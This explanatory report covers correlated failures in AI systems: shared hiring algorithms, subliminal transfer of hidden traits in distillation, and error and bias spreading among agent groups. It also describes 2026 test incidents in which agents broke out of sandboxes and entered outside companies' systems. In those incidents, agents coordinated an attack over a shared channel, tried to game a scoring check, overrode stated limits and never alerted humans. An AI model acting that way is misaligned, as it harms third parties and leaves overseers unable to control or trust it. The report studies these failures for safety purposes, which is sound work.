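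Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who would add $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm's profits. The firms choose in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself, with a 50% chance of getting the order right and a random order otherwise. Or it can buy an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking, which is correct 53% of the time and random otherwise. The table shows a firm's expected profit from its hire.

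| | Competitor makes its own ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm makes its own ranking | $127,083 | $126,208 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $129,458 | $126,500 |

Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both use it, each expects to earn $126,500, less than the $127,083 each would expect if both used their own, less accurate rankings. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses later gets the next name on a list that may be wrong. If it assessed the remaining candidates itself, it might notice a good one that its competitor missed.

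Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are. But the loss can be small. In this example it is less than 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in a related model of hiring, where monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

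### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Employers that use the same algorithm could also all reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to its own language model. If 20 firms chose independently, the chance that all of them would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all used one model for the same job, they would all reject the same 75% of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random from the 20 available, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That is far fewer than with a single model, but an applicant's chance of getting an interview was only about as good as with five or six independent firms.

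Data from real employers show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to decide whether to recommend them. There were 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

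The researchers also had the vendor run nearly 500 of its models on a sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 11% of the models. But an applicant who applied to a realistic selection of jobs needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. This contrast suggests that the shared vendor was responsible, but the difficulty adjustment is a reason for caution. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates, whereas the researchers had designed the invented résumés to be equally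 appealing, which removed most of that effect. The pymetrics models also reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so some of the agreement came from shared information rather than from similar models.

### The case for a single hiring algorithm

Raghavan, a co-author of the 2021 result, and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics have exaggerated the danger. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as several different ones would. With a shared algorithm, the first firm to choose hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second, and so on until all the jobs are filled. Using several algorithms changes who is left without a job, and can exclude someone whom every firm ranks second if each firm hires only its favourite.

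This is consistent with the high rejection rates, which concern who gets an interview or a recommendation. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview often has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. Kim and colleagues' own simulation of a complete job market supports part of Hedden and Raghavan's case. When all firms used the same language model, applicants who found work got jobs at firms they liked better, because the top candidates received many offers and could choose between them. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. But firms were less likely to hire the best candidates than when they used different models.

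The argument depends on employers filling a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that turns down a borrower doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. If every bank's model makes the same mistake about a person, that person may get no loan, and nobody else necessarily gains.

Hedden and Raghavan also simulated how well firms hired with 1,000 candidates. Hiring was worst when all the firms used a single ordinary algorithm, and clearly better when each firm used its own. It was best when the firms shared one algorithm that averaged all their separate assessments, because every decision then used all the available information. In principle, an industry can therefore use a single algorithm and still benefit from diversity, although someone would have to pay to collect and combine the assessments.

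The simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent. Each assessment has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging ten independent assessments reduces this to 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.65, as in Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings, averaging ten would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.41. Averaging assessments from several language models would therefore improve accuracy much less than it does in the simulation.

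Hedden and Raghavan consider the strongest objection to be that a shared system may stop collecting information about people it has underestimated. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it to others, and then never gets evidence that the candidate was good. In a second simulation, people made 1,000 choices between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. When they all shared one record, an unlucky start could make everyone abandon the better option. When they were split into groups with separate records, they were more likely to discover which option was better. A platform could get the same benefit by sometimes recommending candidates it has little information about, but each recruiter would rather see the candidates who look best now.

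## Experiments on how a fault passes between AI models and agents

Measurements of shared wrong answers come from models that do not interact. In practice, developers train models on text written by other models, and agents exchange messages while they work, so a fault in one model can spread to others.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is a cheap way to pass on skills. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, July 2025) reported that distillation can also pass on traits that seem unrelated to the training data.

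*Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give one copy of a base model, the teacher, some trait, such as a fondness for owls. They have the teacher generate output unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and discard anything that might be linked to it. Then they train another copy of the same base model, the student, on the rest. The student can become fond of owls even though this training data contains only numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different random weights.

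A toy model shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. Its fondness for owls is three times the first weight minus the second, and its answer to an unrelated question is the sum of the two. To make a teacher, a researcher changes the weights to 1.3 and 0.9. The fondness rises from 2 to 3, and the unrelated answer rises from 2 to 2.2. A student with the original weights then learns to give the teacher's answer, 2.2. Training raises both its weights to 1.1, so its fondness for owls rises from 2 to 2.2, a fifth of the teacher's increase.

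More generally, let v be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each unrelated answer responds to each weight. The teacher's answers shift by Jv, and a small training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between the two changes is

v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

which is never negative. A student that starts from the same weights therefore tends to move towards the teacher, whatever the data are about. There is no such guarantee for a different base model. If fondness for owls were the first weight minus three times the second, the same training would lower it by 0.2.

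### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that using different base models would block this route. Tang and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a certain animal. They then measured how much more likely these students were to name that animal than control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

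| What teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians leave out students that did not exceed every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the last column shows. Different starting weights make strong transfer rare but still possible, as the largest increase in the bottom row was 61 points.

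The protection seems weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one increasingly common method, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that same-model pairs had no consistent advantage with this method, and that a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions animals. In a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left out animal names, and almost none remained from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore depend on the probabilities of words that name the preference, which developers can find and remove.

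Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and report that it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. In an earlier study cited in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers repeated the process over several rounds with seven traits. The traits usually faded or held steady.

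A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines 30 favourite colours and finds that a teacher's preference for one colour can make a student more likely to name another. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known trait could miss the changed preference.

If a company fine-tunes ten agents from one base model and then trains each on the others' output, a flaw might spread between them even if every mention of it is removed from that output. Training an agent on the output of a model from another family would be safer, especially if the agent is trained only on that model's text. But most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in models far smaller than commercial ones, so we can infer little from it about how readily a serious alignment flaw would spread.

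### One body of text split among 16 models

Training on other models' output can also make models perform worse. A model that repeatedly trains on its own output loses information about the original data and repeats its own errors, a decline known as model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether a group of different models would resist model collapse better than a single model.

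The researchers gave a fixed body of Wikipedia text to one model, or split it randomly into equal parts for groups of two, four or 16. The models in each group began as copies of the same small base model, but training on different parts of the text made them differ. Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its part. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models again, for ten rounds in all. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each model in a group of 16 received a sixteenth of it.

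After each round, Hodel and West measured the models' perplexity on real text that was not in their training data. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

More diversity did not always help. The single model performed best at first because it had the most data. Averaged over ten rounds, four models performed best for both of the small model families in the main experiment. For a larger model with 350 million parameters, the best number was 16, the highest tested. The best number rose with the number of rounds and was still rising after the tenth in a 20-round test. The group of 16 started out poorly but improved, while the single model rapidly got worse.

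Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed the best number of models. Developers who keep adding human writing to their training data might therefore still benefit from diversity.

Hodel and West explain the result by arguing that a model learns little from its own writing, which reflects what it has already learned, while another model's writing may contain information it has lost. Their design makes this effect hard to isolate, because a model in a larger group also receives less text, and training on less text does less harm once the text is bad. After further tests, they concluded that the amount of data could not fully explain the result, but it may explain part of it.

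Sharing output preserved knowledge in this experiment, but it could also spread a hidden trait through subliminal learning, which is strongest when models share a base model, as all the models in a group did here. All 16 models would also have started with any error in that base model. The experiment is evidence for varying the training data, but weaker evidence about the value of varying the base models.

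### What an error amplification of 17 means

Working agents can pass on errors much faster, through messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how a group's structure affects this. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and programming.

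| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of what the agents wrote. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a group that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as many.

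Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents and 1.01 for agents under a coordinator. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. Even the ranking calls for caution, because error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the groups.

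The independent agents also did not vote on an answer. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake went into the result. N-version programming compares the outputs of independently written programs so that correct answers can outvote wrong ones. The low score of the independent groups is evidence against leaving out this comparison, but it doesn't show that independence itself is harmful.

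*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of the benefit of checking. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any error ruins the result. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the task fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With four agents that each have an error rate of p = 5%, the failure rate without checks is 18.5%, 3.7 times that of a single agent. The coordinator has to catch three-quarters of the errors to bring the rate back to about 5%. This assumes that the agents err independently and that the coordinator catches every kind of error equally well. A coordinator that runs on the same base model as its workers could miss the errors they share.

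Coordination roughly quadrupled the number of turns, and whether it helped depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time, groups with a coordinator solved 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, these groups solved 28%, compared with 57% for a single agent. Using a group tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, so adding agents may do less to improve accuracy as models get better.

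### Larger models that did not correct each other

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the structure of a group matters more for safety than the quality of its models. They had four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. In one arrangement, each agent read the earlier agents' opinions before giving its own, and the last one decided. They varied the order of the agents.

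Changing only the order in which the agents went changed the approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, even with large models. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first. Agents using a model with 3 billion parameters agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those using models with 70 billion or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models writing more persuasive explanations, which the later agents accept.

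All four agents in a run used the same capable model, so they might have reached the same decision about an application without reading each other's opinions. The effect of order shows that the agents influenced one another, but the near-perfect agreement doesn't show how much of it came from deference.

The finding also does not apply to every group of capable models. Kim and colleagues tested newer, more capable models and found that structures with a coordinator or a debate reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. In those structures, agents had to examine or challenge each other's work. An agent that only reads earlier opinions before giving its own may have less reason to look for mistakes.

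### A biased member on a mixed panel

If copies of one model defer to each other, a panel of different models might resist a faulty member better. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of panel in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. Four AI evaluators scored job applicants from 1 to 5 over five rounds, and saw one another's scores and reasons after each round. Each of the 200 résumés had 40 versions that differed only in details hinting at the applicant's gender and ethnicity, so different scores for versions of the same résumé indicated bias.

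The researchers instructed one of the four evaluators to be biased for two rounds. The other three, which had no such instructions, also began to favour some groups, and the bias persisted after the researchers restored the faulty evaluator to normal. The bias did the most lasting damage when they introduced it early, before the panel had settled on its scores.

The same thing happened when each of the four evaluators ran on a different model, regardless of which one was biased. Mixing the models may have weakened the effect, but it did not prevent it. This is probably because the bias reached the other three models through an apparently professional argument rather than a flaw of their own, and the same argument can sway models from different developers. Design diversity gives less protection against a fault that arrives in a message than against one inside a design.

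Ganesh and colleagues also had agents review computer code for security flaws. Reviews cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half, but some types became more common in the code reviewers approved. Models from different developers shared several of these blind spots, and mixing the models did not remove them. A company that looked only at the overall rate would see an improvement, but attackers could find the same remaining flaws in many companies' programs.

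### Checks, links and separate first answers

A checking step often has time to catch an error before its effects show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, 90% of the runs contained evidence that contradicted the error, but the agents did not use it. A checker would often have had the evidence it needed, but only if it looked for contradictions instead of reading the latest summary.

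Checks can also determine how much an agent trusts its sources. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests such a defence against false claims in a group of different models. It measures spread with the reproduction number from epidemiology, here roughly the number of agents that pick up a false claim from each agent that holds it. The defence lowered this number from 1.08 to 0.81, and a false claim dies out when the number is below 1. At 0.81, a claim would reach an average of about five agents in a large group, including the one where it started (1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5). The defence also helped groups that used a single model, which suggests that the mixture of models was not the main cause of the improvement. It worked less well when more than 30% of the checks were unreliable.

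Reducing the number of links between agents limits how often each one receives the same error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this repeated exposure. If each neighbour that repeats a false claim has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three neighbours have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). If all three got the claim from the same source, their agreement adds no evidence, but the agent may still treat it as confirmation.

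However, a group with few links depends heavily on each of them. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), faults in the messages themselves caused chains and hierarchies to fail on about 97% of the tasks they could otherwise complete, compared with 37 to 62% for a flat structure. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19 to 27% of the failed runs, whereas switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. A central coordinator thus helps against a worker's mistake but is vulnerable to a garbled message. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) adds that the spread of an error depends on the links, where the error enters and which agent's output becomes the final result.

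A group can also have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. This prevents copying but doesn't remove errors that come from a shared base model. Bajaj and colleagues also tested this arrangement, with a fifth agent as judge. It eliminated the effect of order, and it need not be slow because the four agents can work at the same time. But accuracy depended on the judge. With a small model as judge, the group approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. With a larger model, it still distinguished between applicants, approving 90% of those with good credit and 75% of those with poor credit.

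### Australian guidance on groups of similar agents

In *Scaling Sameness*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, advises companies and governments on these risks. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of a group whose agents share the same weaknesses. It warns that such a failure looks like successful confirmation, because every agent confidently gives the same wrong answer. It therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. It also suggests varying the models, training methods and instructions, and adding human review and checks based on fixed rules.

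The experiments support some of this advice more than the rest. Using different base models reduces the transfer of hidden traits through text, but Ganesh and colleagues found that mixing models did not keep a biased agent from influencing a panel. Rule-based checks have an advantage here because arguments can't change their results. A program that compares the scores of two otherwise identical résumés would detect the bias however well the evaluators justified it.

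If large models agree 99.9% of the time after reading each other's opinions, an alarm for unanimous decisions would go off almost constantly, so agreement among first answers, recorded before any discussion, would be more informative. The Gradient Institute acknowledges that diversity may reduce consistency and efficiency somewhat. The results of a small web research test by Kim and colleagues fit this. Groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when they mixed strong and weak models than when they used only the strong model, though mixed groups that debated scored about 2 points higher.

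In August 2026 the Australian government published a longer analysis that it had funded, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Reid and colleagues also work at the Gradient Institute, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of the same view. The report focuses on who is able to act. It distinguishes agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Reid and colleagues argue that with each step away from a single organisation, new kinds of failure appear and more of the remedies lie outside any one organisation's control.

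In all the experiments on messages, the researchers controlled every agent, as a single organisation would. They could appoint a coordinator, cut links or hide the first answers. A company that deals with its suppliers' agents can do this only if the suppliers agree. On the open internet, it may not know which base model another agent uses. It can still check incoming claims against its own records and limit what its agents may do based on a message.

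## The same failure at four developers: AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned for these agents to exchange messages, whereas researchers in the laboratory experiments chose which agents could communicate. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. These incidents are relevant to two hopes about relying on many AIs: that agents will restrain one another, and that separate developers will make different mistakes.

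### About 1,200 agents and no alarm

OpenAI was using a test, ExploitGym, to measure how well its models can attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program, and its instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation, but some found a channel they could share. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from the agents' messages and the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

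About 1,200 agents used the channel between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An estimated 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing.

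A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Their stated reasons were that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Some instead raised concerns on the shared channel, where only other agents would read them.

The agents had developed a custom of announcing an action and giving others a chance to veto it. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. But agents used the custom mainly to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent with a riskier proposal allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

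The group also failed to correct a factual mistake. Within hours, agents had found an illegitimate way to produce answers the test would accept. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they got those answers. OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it. The main reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn about the scoring system, which was a motive for 97 of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues examined from the busiest hour of recruitment.

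Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff traced suspicious activity on 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages, but decided they did not need to stop the run.

### Did the agents copy each other?

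Seven hundred agents might do the same thing because they influence each other (contagion) or because they all respond alike to the same situation (common exposure). Both seem to have happened here.

The tasks provide the clearest evidence for common exposure. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible to solve by the permitted method. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for another way, and many ended up on the same channel.

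Messages on the channel strongly affected what the agents did. The share of agents there that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers. Some agents acted as managers. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which bears on the theoretical debate about whether AIs would collude.

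The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped these agents. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents' own objections played no visible part in ending the attack.

### What training had reinforced

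OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI concluded in its report that training had also rewarded behaviour nobody wanted. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

OpenAI then reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model. As training went on, the model had tried more often to probe systems outside its task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not allowed to share, had risen sharply. This is a design error in the sense used for crops and software, because every agent on the model had the same tendencies before it read any messages.

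GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less prone than the research model to join the attack. The transcripts of agents that used the channel include 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 62% of its agents on the channel joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. These percentages are rough because they are based on rounded estimates. The agents also had different amounts of time to work, and OpenAI found that those with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to end up on the channel, so the gap may not come from the models themselves.

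Even if Sol was more reluctant, its agents did not restrain the others. One Sol agent repeated a central step of the intrusion on another Hugging Face machine, and others copied protected data. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. Using several models from the same developer did not confine the problem to one of them.

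### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's first public statement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models' instructions described a fictional target and stated that there was no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake.

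Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model first concluded that it was working on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was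 unable to abort its task.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). But we can't infer why a model entered a company's systems just from the fact that it did, so the comparison of causes has to rely mainly on the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

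### Different faults in the same kind of test

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic's four incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | About 700 in a joint attack | Seven separate runs with no contact between agents |
| How they reached the internet | They broke out of a closed environment | A partner's mistake left the connection open |
| Instructions about limits | Use only the specified weakness | None about which systems were off limits |
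| Typical reasoning | The attack is out of bounds but useful | The target is simulated or part of the exercise |
| Usual safeguards against cyberattacks | Reduced on purpose | Reduced on purpose |

Both developers had told capable models to attack something, reduced the safeguards that would normally interfere, and let the models work for many hours in an environment that was less closed than intended. The open connection was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

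Only OpenAI's agents had the shared channel and the training in collaboration, and confusion about what was real was mostly limited to Anthropic's. Similar training for persistence is a plausible common cause, but only OpenAI has traced the behaviour to rewards in training. Anthropic also describes its models as too willing to do harm to complete a task. It found no single root cause for their biased reasoning about evidence, which did not become more frequent during training.

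Knight and Leveson found that many of their programs failed together because the same inputs triggered unrelated faults. The incidents of 2026 look similar. OpenAI's agents overrode a limit they had recognised, Mythos 5 misjudged where it was, and Opus 4.7 misjudged what it had permission to attack. Fixing one of these faults would not fix the others, but the same kind of test exposed them all. Buying models from both developers would therefore protect somewhat against any one false belief, but much less against this kind of situation.

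### How far the evidence reaches

The tests are weak evidence of how often the same models would do this for ordinary customers. OpenAI later measured a model's tendency to compromise other systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products can reduce it more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

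The count of four developers is also hard to interpret. It is a minimum, because developers that have not reviewed their own tests, as Anthropic urged them to, may have incidents they don't know about, and even a review can miss some. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained its fourth incident. A second search started from 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. There is also no list of developers that ran similar tests without trouble. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

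The count of refusals at OpenAI may be inaccurate. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, search them. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. It may have missed some refusals or described some agents too charitably. The researchers did check samples by hand, and an actual warning to OpenAI's staff would probably have come to light in other ways.

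OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

### What a mixed population might have changed

Nobody ran the same test with agents from several developers, so the effect of mixing them can only be inferred. Mixing them would probably not have prevented every intrusion, because a single agent can cause one, and all of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone.

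In Anthropic's later simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If ten agents act independently and each has a 30% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Replacing half of a group of ten Mythos 5 agents with the newer models would lower the expected number of harmful agents from 8 to 5.5, while replacing all of them would lower it to 3. When a single agent can do the damage, using only the safest available model is better than mixing it with less safe ones. The real rates could be quite different, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

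Raising an alarm works the other way round, because one agent that alerts a human may be enough to stop hundreds. Suppose 100 of the agents on OpenAI's channel had run on a different model, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack. The chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This is the best argument for a mixed population in this case, but the 1% is invented. Agents on another model might also have struggled to find anyone to report to, in which case adding more of them would not have helped. They might also have joined in after reading the others' messages, as the biased evaluator in Ganesh and colleagues' experiment swayed panel members that ran on different models.

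A fresh copy of the same model might provide some of the missing independence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the information that the model had received from outside systems during its incident. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so in its reasoning for only about 1%. Much of the error therefore came from what the agent had already done and written, which a second copy would not share unless it read the same history.

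The history can mislead a checker too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A checker also needs the power to stop the agent. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this more often but continued about as often as before. Telling it plainly that it was connected to a live system on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

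## The proposal to rely on many different AIs

None of the developers whose models entered outside systems in 2026 could guarantee how those models would behave. If perfect alignment is impossible, one response is to stop depending on any single AI. Several researchers propose a varied population of AIs in which the sound ones notice a faulty one and limit the harm it does.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes one version of the proposal, published in the journal PNAS Nexus. The researchers argue mathematically that an AI with general intelligence will inevitably explore behaviour nobody planned for, so no developer can guarantee its alignment. They recommend a diverse ecosystem of AIs instead, which they call "agentic neurodivergence". Each AI would be partly aligned with different human values, none would dominate, and the others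 would counterbalance any that became harmful.

If the impossibility result is right, it applies to every AI in the ecosystem, so all of them could be misaligned. They can counterbalance each other only if their faults differ, for example if one AI overstates the risks of a medical treatment and another understates them.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, consider the objection that many interacting AIs have more points of failure than one well-aligned system and are harder to oversee. They reply that a single aligned AI is itself a single point of failure. If its alignment is subtly wrong, or the world changes in a way its training did not cover, there is no second system, competitor or outside check. They cite the internet, immune systems and ecological networks as examples of resilient distributed systems. But American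 corn came from more than a hundred seed companies in 1970 and was still vulnerable to one fungus, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing".

There is also a political case for many AIs. A government or company that controlled the only powerful AI would have no rival able to restrain it. Supporters add that having more AIs raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, and that people could side with that one in a conflict they could not win alone. If ten AIs each have an independent 20% chance of being well aligned, there is an 89% chance that at least one is, but it is almost certain that at least one is not. Which matters more depends on whether one well-aligned AI can do more to prevent a catastrophe than one badly aligned AI can do to cause it.

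### Dividing the work among specialised AIs

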